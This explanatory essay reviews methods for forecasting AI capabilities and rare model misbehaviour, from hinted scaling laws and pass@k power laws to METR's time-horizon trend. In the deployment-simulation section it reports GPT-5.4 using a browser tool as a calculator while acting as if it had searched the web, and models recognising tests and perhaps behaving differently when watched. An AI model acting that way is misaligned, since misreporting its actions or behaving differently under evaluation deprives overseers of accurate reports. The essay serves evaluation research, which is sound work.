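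Luck may have helped produce these averages, though. On Delphi, once the gap exceeded a factor of ten, forecasts were much too low with masking alone and much too high with truncation alone, and there is no general reason why two such errors should cancel. Van Adrichem and colleagues also chose the formula after looking at hinted scores from whole families, including the large models they later held out.

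A hint can improve a forecast only if a nearly capable model can exploit it better than a hopeless one. In a control experiment, models were given the right answer with probability $H$, so a model with unhinted accuracy $a$ scored $H + (1-H)a$. At $H = 0.5$, a model that knows nothing and a model on the verge of success both score 50%, because $a$ is zero for both. The paper proves that a hint whose effect depends only on the unhinted score can't improve the best possible forecast.

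### Sampling until something works

An older approach keeps the same task but measures success more finely. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model try each problem until it had succeeded $r$ times, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimated its success rate as $r/K$, where $K$ is the number of attempts. With $r = 1$, a model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 scores 0.005%, instead of the zero it would get on an ordinary test.

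To save time they set $r$ to 1 or 2, which biases the estimate upward. With $r = 1$ and a true success rate of one in 10,000, the estimate is on average about nine times too high, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. This factor grows as successes become rarer, so it is largest for the weakest models.

Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used those of up to 1.5 billion to predict the largest one's scores. The models had at most 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest used only about 2.6 times the compute of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline result, the best of four cases, was on the programming benchmark HumanEval, where the predicted score was 5.987% and the actual score was 5.990%, a deviation of 0.05%. On a task of guessing films from emoji, the same method predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%,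 an error of about a fifth.

The harder test was a set of eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns for the model to pick up from examples. On three of them, one or two of the smallest models still had no success after 100,000 attempts. On the other five, performance grew faster at larger sizes than the power law fitted to small models predicted. Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, improvement would slow down if a task required a chain of steps that each followed the power law, so multi-step reasoning can't explain the acceleration. They suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, where one that improves slowly does better at first and one that improves quickly overtakes it later. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better, but they say they only fitted the results on these tasks and did not predict them.

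The number of samples needed also rises very quickly as models get smaller. Suppose a model succeeds 6% of the time and the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as $N^{-0.4}$, where $N$ is its number of parameters. A model ten times smaller succeeds about once in 1,200 attempts, and one a hundred times smaller succeeds about once in 50 million. Repeated sampling can't be used on multiple-choice questions, because guessing gives a correct answer within a few attempts.

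Van Adrichem and colleagues tried repeated attempts as a fourth kind of hint, counting each doubling of the number of attempts as one step of help. This method generally did better than the ordinary curve, but it did worse than masking and truncation together.

### Fine-tuning to bring the climb forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained weak models further on examples of the task itself. Such training, called fine-tuning, makes the climb in accuracy start at a weaker model, and more examples move it further. They described accuracy as flat down to some loss $E$ and rising in a straight line below it, with

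$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $c$ are fitted constants. To forecast an ordinary model, they reduce $D$ to the handful of examples that a normal prompt contains. This gives the loss at which the climb will begin, but not how high it will go.

They fitted the formula to partly trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, nearly all of which still scored no better than guessing, and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss on all four benchmarks. When they left out the stronger copies, they could forecast the ability about four times ahead in compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about twice ahead on the other two.

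Their margin of 0.1 nats is generous for how far ahead the forecasts looked. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the 2022 loss formula, lowering the loss by that amount, from 2.14 to 2.04, takes eight times more compute. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than the gap in compute it was forecasting across. The comparison is rough because the tokenizer and data differ, and many of the predictions were much closer than the margin allowed.

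Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning works. It might speed up a change in the network that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it might only bring out an ability that was already there. They also doubt that it will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Starting an agent halfway

A base model, one that has had no post-training, usually can't issue the well-formed commands that a coding agent needs, so it fails every task however much it knows about code. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) first had stronger models solve the tasks. They replayed each successful attempt, ran the task's tests after every change to the code, and found the first step at which the tests passed. Then they started a base model from the point just before that step.

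From there they measured how much probability the base model assigned to the successful edit, whether it could pick that edit out from three failed ones, and whether any of several edits of its own would pass. Each measure ranked ten base models in much the same order as their post-trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The rank correlation was 0.96 for the first measure, using attempts from a different benchmark, compared with −0.39 for the models' HumanEval scores.

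This method is close to truncation, with a partly finished repair as the hint, but it answers a narrower question. Yu and colleagues rank existing models for a developer choosing one to post-train. They don't forecast a score or extrapolate to a larger model.

### Abilities beyond the whole ladder

The main hinting results exclude families in which every model scores zero without hints, on the grounds that the forecast is then trivial. They also exclude families in which every model scores above zero. In the remaining families, the smallest models lack the ability and the largest are known to have it. These cases fairly test whether hints can predict when an ability will appear, given that it does, but they can't show how often the method would predict an ability that doesn't appear.

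The appendix to *Hinted Scaling Laws* plots forecasts for three of the omitted pairs but doesn't give the forecast errors. In one, Qwen3 on AIME, even the smallest model scored 13%. The other two, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on Humanity's Last Exam, are more relevant because scores stayed between 2% and 3.6% at every size and didn't rise steadily. Two flat families are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

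Snell and colleagues did make one forecast for a model larger than any in its series. All three Llama 2 models they used scored close to zero on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. After fine-tuning the models, they predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast because no Llama 2 model of that size exists.

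*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested directly for false alarms in a much simpler setting. Howe trained small transformers to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Before the models gain this ability, they form an internal component that attends to the previous token. In 30 runs that differed only in their seed, the component's appearance gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run.

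Howe also trained networks that could never acquire the ability, because their training text contained no repetition or they had only one layer. The component raised no false alarms in these networks. He then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the component raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability was blocked. The false alarms disappeared when he also required an early trace of the copying behaviour. A signal can therefore look perfect until it is tested on networks that never acquire the ability. Each forecast was made within a single training run, for an ability whose mechanism was already known, so the results provide little evidence about larger models.

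Hints also depend on someone having solved the problem. GSM8K comes with written solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues had frontier models write the solutions and kept only the questions for which they got a correct one. This and other filters left 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so every forecast on that benchmark concerned questions that some existing model could already answer. For a task beyond all current models, people would have to write the solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to find problems that have clear, verified solutions and that models haven't already mastered.

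All these methods start from a task that someone has chosen and knows how to score. The abilities that Wei and colleagues listed in 2022 included the gain that large models get from reasoning step by step. To forecast that gain from small models, a researcher would first have had to think of asking a model to reason that way.

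## What do a limited number of trials show about very many?

Scale can grow while the model stays the same, because people can use it more often or let it attempt a task more times. Evaluators then have to predict what will happen in a very large number of trials from a limited number, which matters most for rare behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an evaluation usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but would occur about ten times in a million.

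### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a behaviour never occurs in $n$ independent trials. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean test is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The statistical rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that never occurred in a set of trials. After 1,000 trials without an event, the limit is 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 events in a million uses. The true rate may well be zero.

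A developer needs three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one expected event in a million uses. A test that relies on counting alone therefore has to be larger than the deployment it covers. Researchers can use fewer trials only if they assume something about how the chance of an event varies between inputs.

### Repeated attempts at a set of problems

The same arithmetic applies to success. Suppose a model attempts each problem in a benchmark $k$ times, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt at a given problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the problem stays unsolved with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$ and is close to $e^{-pk}$ when $p$ is small.

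Problems differ in difficulty, so the unsolved share of the whole benchmark is an average. Let $f(p)$ be the density of success chances across problems:

$$U(k) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

After many attempts, only problems with very small $p$ are left, so the shape of $f$ near zero determines the result. Suppose that $f(p)$ is close to $c\,p^{\,b-1}$ there, with $b$ and $c$ positive. Substituting $z = pk$, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does, gives

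$$U(k) \approx c\int_0^\infty e^{-pk}p^{\,b-1}\,dp = c\,k^{-b}\int_0^\infty e^{-z}z^{\,b-1}\,dz$$

The last integral doesn't depend on $k$, so the unsolved share falls as $k^{-b}$. Informally, $k$ attempts are enough to solve most problems with $p$ well above $1/k$, and the share of problems with $p$ below $1/k$ is proportional to $k^{-b}$.

With $b = 0.3$, making 100 times as many attempts multiplies the unsolved share by $100^{-0.3}$, or about 0.25. The table compares one problem with an invented benchmark in which $f(p) = 0.3\,p^{-0.7}$ over the whole range of $p$.

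| Attempts per problem | One problem with $p = 0.01$, chance it is unsolved | Benchmark with $b = 0.3$, share unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 44% |
| 100 | 37% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 11% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 5.7% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on mathematics problems. In an earlier study, seven Pythia models had made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the unsolved share when most problems are solved, fell as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that on each problem the same quantity fell exponentially, and that the problems' success chances were distributed near zero in roughly the way the power law requires. The exponent they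 calculated from that distribution was close to the one they got by fitting the average curve directly.

The result for individual problems is weaker evidence than it seems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the standard estimator calculates a problem's whole curve from its total number of successes, so the curve would look roughly exponential regardless. The agreement between the two exponents is more informative. However, both exponents came from the same attempts, so their agreement checks the explanation but doesn't test a forecast.

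The exponent depends on the benchmark as well as the model. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that the unsolved share falls faster than any power of $k$ if the benchmark has hardly any problems that the model has only a tiny chance of solving. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers are more interested in results that show a power law.

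A power law can also appear too early. Suppose, in another invented case, that the unsolved share is

$$U(k) = 0.9\,k^{-0.5} + 0.02\,k^{-0.1}$$

The first term makes up almost 90% of the total at 100 attempts, but the second dominates at a million. Extending a straight line through the results at 10 and 100 attempts on a logarithmic plot would give 0.14% of problems still unsolved after a million attempts, but the true share is 0.59%.

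Kazdan and colleagues identify this as one reason straight-line fits extrapolate badly. In their tests, such fits often predicted that the model would solve more than 100% of the problems. They instead fitted a flexible curve, the beta distribution, to the number of successes on each problem, and made more of their attempts on the hardest problems. Their forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts per problem were more accurate than those of earlier methods, including the one Schaeffer and colleagues used. All these methods assume independent attempts, so they don't cover a model that uses an error message to correct its program.

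### Impossible or just very unlikely

Suppose a model has failed all 10,000 attempts at each of five problems in a set of 100, and has solved the rest. Its chance of success per attempt on each of the five might be exactly zero, or it might be one in a million. If it is one in a million, there is still a 95% chance that the model would have failed all 50,000 attempts. But given ten million attempts per problem, it would almost certainly solve all five.

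With unlimited attempts, a model eventually solves every problem whose chance of success per attempt, $p$, is above zero, so the unsolved share is the share of problems with $p$ exactly zero. No finite test can distinguish these from problems with a small enough positive $p$, because for any fixed number of attempts, the chance of at least one success approaches zero as $p$ does.

Fitting a smooth density amounts to assuming that the model eventually solves every problem, because such a density puts no weight on a success chance of exactly zero. Schaeffer and colleagues use the number of problems without a single success by requiring their fitted curve to put the same share of problems below a chance of one divided by the number of samples. But the assumed curve alone determines how those problems are spread within that range. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly assume that every problem's success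 chance $p$ is above zero, and with 10,000 attempts per problem they couldn't measure chances below about one in 10,000.

A language model's chance $p$ of solving a problem is rarely exactly zero, unless the sampling software discards unlikely tokens. But a nonzero $p$ does not mean the model can solve the problem in practice. Unlimited attempts would eventually solve a problem with $p = 10^{-30}$, but a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would probably not have solved it.

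### Forecasting the worst query

To study rare misbehaviour, Jones and colleagues measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific output, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to the output's tokens, so they can measure even very small values without waiting for the output to appear.

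A larger set of queries usually contains a worse worst query. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, allows only a few shapes for the far end of a distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$. The score of the worst query then rises in a straight line with $\ln n$, which is equivalent to

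$$\ln\frac{1}{p_n} = K n^{-d}$$

with positive constants $K$ and $d$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose that $p_n$ is $10^{-6}$ at 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ at 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The formula therefore predicts a $p_n$ of 0.2% at 10,000 queries, 1.7% at 100,000 and 6.5% at a million, even though a developer who sampled one response per query would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour in the test.

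The formula also assumes that some query triggers the behaviour almost every time, because $p_n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If no query could trigger it more than 5% of the time, the scores might follow the same line for a while before levelling off.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic Claude models. For harmful outputs, they used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of over a thousand on average. Misses were more often too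 high than too low, which is the safer direction.

They also forecast the chance of at least one bad response when each query gets a single response. That chance can be high even if no single query is especially likely to produce one. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries for sets of 10,000 to 500,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

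Another experiment used multiple-choice questions to test for misaligned actions, such as seeking power, under different sets of instructions to the model. Across all questions, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. On questions where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where developers most need a forecast.

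The forecasts extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is twice as far on a logarithmic scale, though Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. Forecasts based on ten scores from a small test also depend a lot on chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries reliably approximated the risk in the other 70%, but the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller one.

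### When deployment differs from the test

Both the rule of three and the extreme-value method assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of conversations about a new use of the model, and never otherwise. If the test contains no such conversations, even a million trials will miss the behaviour, and the rule of three will give an upper limit of three per million conversations. If the new use then makes up 2% of conversations in deployment, the actual rate is 200 per million. More trials from the old distribution would lower the limit further below the actual rate.

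Jones and colleagues didn't test such shifts. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but note that users may find new applications and that attackers adapt to the model.

OpenAI has tested how well past conversations can be used to predict a new model's misbehaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next response, and measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared these rates with those after release. Most forecasts for three GPT-5-series models were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better for most of the rates that changed substantially.

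The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main cause was the difference between the simulated and real environments, not a change in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Matching the deployment distribution therefore means matching the tools and software around the model as well as the queries.

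Older inputs made the forecasts worse. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

A test can also differ from deployment because the model can recognise that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, repeating that test gives a more precise estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in the test, but not of how often it occurs in deployment.

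Even a faithful simulation can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues propose sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the imbalance. If a failure is a thousand times more common in the chosen sample, each case counts as a thousandth of a case. This could reduce the number of trials needed, but it wouldn't help with failures that arise only when a new model can do things that never came up in the old conversations.

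## What do forecasts of AI progress assume when they extend a trend?

People who forecast when AI will reach some level of ability usually extrapolate over calendar time, not over scale or the number of trials. Many of them start from the same graph, first published in March 2025 by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. It shows the length of software tasks that the best models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, considered the benchmark used for the graph the best for extrapolating to very capable systems.

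To extend the graph, a forecaster has to choose a shape for the curve and assume that whatever produced past growth will continue. The result also depends on whether an hour on the vertical axis means the same thing for long tasks as for short ones.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the benchmark that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR determines how long each task takes people. Skilled professionals typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

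Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

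In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. This curve is so shallow that the formula still gives the model a 22% chance of completing a 100-hour task.

AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. The model's chance of success also varies between 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

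This calculation doesn't use release dates. METR plots the resulting horizons against release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of $h$. The slope gives the doubling time. Like any trend over time, the line doesn't isolate the effect of scale. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thinks that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and from better harnesses, not from larger models, but the graph can't show whether he is right.

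### From 12 hours to a working month

METR counts a working month as 167 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes $\log_2(167/12) = 3.8$ doublings, and the forecast date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, METR's January 2026 estimate | 11 months |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, METR's January 2026 estimate | 16 months |
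| 207 days | Close to METR's original estimate of seven months | 26 months |
| 129 days | Models since 2023, data to April 2026 | 16 months |
| 188 days | All models since 2019, data to April 2026 | 23 months |

The first three doubling times predate a correction METR made in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but the doubling time for models since 2023 hardly changed. The last two doubling times come from a chart by Dror Poleg, who took them from METR's later results file.

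The table implies a one-month horizon between January 2027 and April 2028, counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's original forecast, which extended the slower trend from early 2025, was for 2030.

The starting point is uncertain too. If the 12-hour estimate is off by a factor of two, the date shifts by one doubling time, or three to seven months. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend would take 22 months to reach 167 hours if it started at 5 hours, and six months if it started at 66.

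The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in those times, including from attempts in which people failed. Counting those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same.

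An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, raised a related worry in a January 2026 note for METR. Most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

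### Will growth stay exponential?

METR's case for an exponential is mostly empirical. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The left half of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling, much as they can change the estimated floor of a loss curve.

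Other forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential. A system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Kwa calls this a good argument.

A simple model shows what an infinite horizon would require. Suppose an agent has a constant chance $\lambda$ per hour of making a fatal mistake. It completes a task of $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its 50% horizon is $\ln 2/\lambda$. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles the horizon, but the horizon stays finite unless the rate falls to zero. An agent that noticed and repaired its own mistakes could have an infinite horizon, because its errors would no longer accumulate. The model doesn't predict when that will happen, and the horizon could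 keep growing exponentially for a long time first.

Forecasters turn the idea into dates by assuming that each doubling takes a fixed fraction $r$ of the time the previous one took. If the first takes $d$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_n = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

When $r$ is below 1, the total approaches $d/(1-r)$ as the number of doublings grows, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

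| Horizon to reach | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 13 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| One working year | 22 months | 30 months | 41 months |
| 100 working years | 31 months | 56 months | 112 months |
| Infinite | 40 months | never | never |

The fastest and slowest assumptions give dates about four months apart for a one-month horizon, which is less than the uncertainty about the starting point, but nearly seven years apart for a horizon of 100 working years. Kwa says that changing a parameter of this kind in the AI Futures Project's model can move the date of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to set it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same general point in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on his blog thezvi, although he expects very fast progress in 2027.

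The pseudonymous critic titotal objected in 2025 to the use of such curves in *AI 2027*, arguing that the forecast gave little justification for their shape and that they matched past horizons poorly. Another weakness is that the date of an infinite horizon, $d/(1-r)$, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A forecaster could replace 12 hours with 12 seconds, keep the same first doubling time, and still get an infinite horizon after 40 months. The assumed shortening of the doubling time therefore affects such a forecast far more than anything METR measured about current models.

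### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data were equally consistent with growth that levels off. They fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models released up to November 2025:

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

In this formula $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, after which it gains fewer minutes each month, fell on 6 June 2025.

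Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but their results imply that it is below about five and a quarter hours. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection with a horizon of 137 minutes. The curve's mean squared error across the 15 models was 27 (in square minutes), so no model can be more than about 20 minutes off the curve. The curve was therefore at most about 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out and lower at the inflection, where a sigmoid like this reaches half its ceiling.

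METR has since measured time horizons of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison with earlier measurements is imperfect because METR has enlarged its task suite and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to 5 hours. Even so, a plateau at the fitted level now looks very unlikely.

Ge and colleagues' fitting method helps explain the error. They minimised errors in the time horizon in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm. Measured in minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5 is far larger than a tenfold miss on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds at most, so a handful of recent models determined almost the whole shape of the curve.

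Their broader hypothesis is that AI progress comes from several technologies, each of which improves along a sigmoid, and that the contributions multiply. A technology adds exponential growth before its inflection point and almost none afterwards. The overall growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to the number of technologies that haven't yet reached their inflection points. With four equally important technologies, growth would slow to three quarters of its original rate when the first passed its inflection point, to half when the second did, and so on.

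Ge and colleagues fitted a model with two technologies, base models and reasoning, and estimated inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast was close to METR's until about July 2026 and flattened afterwards. METR's exponential in effect assumes that developers will find new technologies about as fast as gains from the old ones run out. Ge and colleagues accept that this is plausible but say that the data alone aren't enough to tell whether it is true.

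Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data in a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong and similarly concluded that they can't be used to distinguish between trajectories. A good fit to past horizons is therefore weak evidence about the next few years, although the curves aren't all equally likely, since horizons measured later have already counted against one sigmoid.

### Whether equal steps on the graph are equal

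On METR's graph, going from 3 to 30 minutes looks as big as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first is much easier for AI. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve $f$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

$P$ is the chance of success and $\alpha$ is the model's ability. All 26 models in the data share the same $f$ and $\beta$. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks of 3 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models, so a small improvement could increase the length of task a model can complete across most of that range.

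The new curves also predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide.

This finding therefore affects estimates of past progress more than estimates of current capability. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023. The next three doublings, to about half an hour, lay almost entirely in the flat region, so a doubling time fitted from 2023 onwards is based partly on easy doublings. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may also rise unusually slowly or quickly among tasks longer than any in the current suite.

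They also plotted the models' abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. METR's graph may therefore measure ability on this suite well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. In the fitted model, a given increase in ability multiplies an AI model's odds of success on every task by the same factor, so distances between models on the graph have a definite meaning within the suite.

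Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such spacing measures capability itself. To say that AI is accelerating, one needs an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Benchmarks put models in roughly the right order, but Lewis argues that a small step in score could correspond to a large one in capability, or the reverse.

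An invented example shows how much the choice of axis can matter. Five models come out at equal intervals, each with twice the horizon of the one before it, and $\beta$ is 1 for all of them.

| Horizon | Doublings so far | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 64-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 80% | 1.5% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 89% | 3% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 97% | 11% |
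| 16 hours | 4 | 98% | 20% |

All four columns describe the same models, but progress accelerates in the first and last, stays steady in the second and slows in the third.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, doesn't solve this problem. Like Nguyen and Fithian's method, it comes from item-response theory, a statistical approach that test designers use to estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. It covers more kinds of task than METR's graph, but its points have no outside meaning comparable to the time a task takes a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the index would rise 15 points a year if the horizon doubled every four months. A steady rise on the index and an exponential rise in hours can therefore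 represent the same progress.

The choice of scale matters for a recent claim about how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own capability index, the ratio was 1.9.

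The claim "twice as fast" compares points gained recently with points gained lower on the index. If the recent points represent smaller improvements, the true acceleration is smaller. METR cautioned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement. It also cautioned that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the question closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

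The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounted for about 80% of it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

Forecasts of concrete events avoid Lewis's objection because the quantity being forecast is a date, and dates have an interval scale. A forecaster might estimate when a model will first solve half of a fixed set of problems, or when a company will let AI run a certain job without supervision. The forecaster can use whichever curve has best predicted such events, without claiming that its units measure capability.

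But the forecaster still has to know which value on the curve corresponds to the event. Kwa points out that a three-year horizon has no settled meaning, since it could describe an AI that replaces an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one that does the whole job alone. None of the tasks in the suite he was discussing involved repeated exchanges with a person, so results on them can't show which reading is right. The reply works well for predicting the next benchmark result, but less well for the large changes that people most want to forecast.

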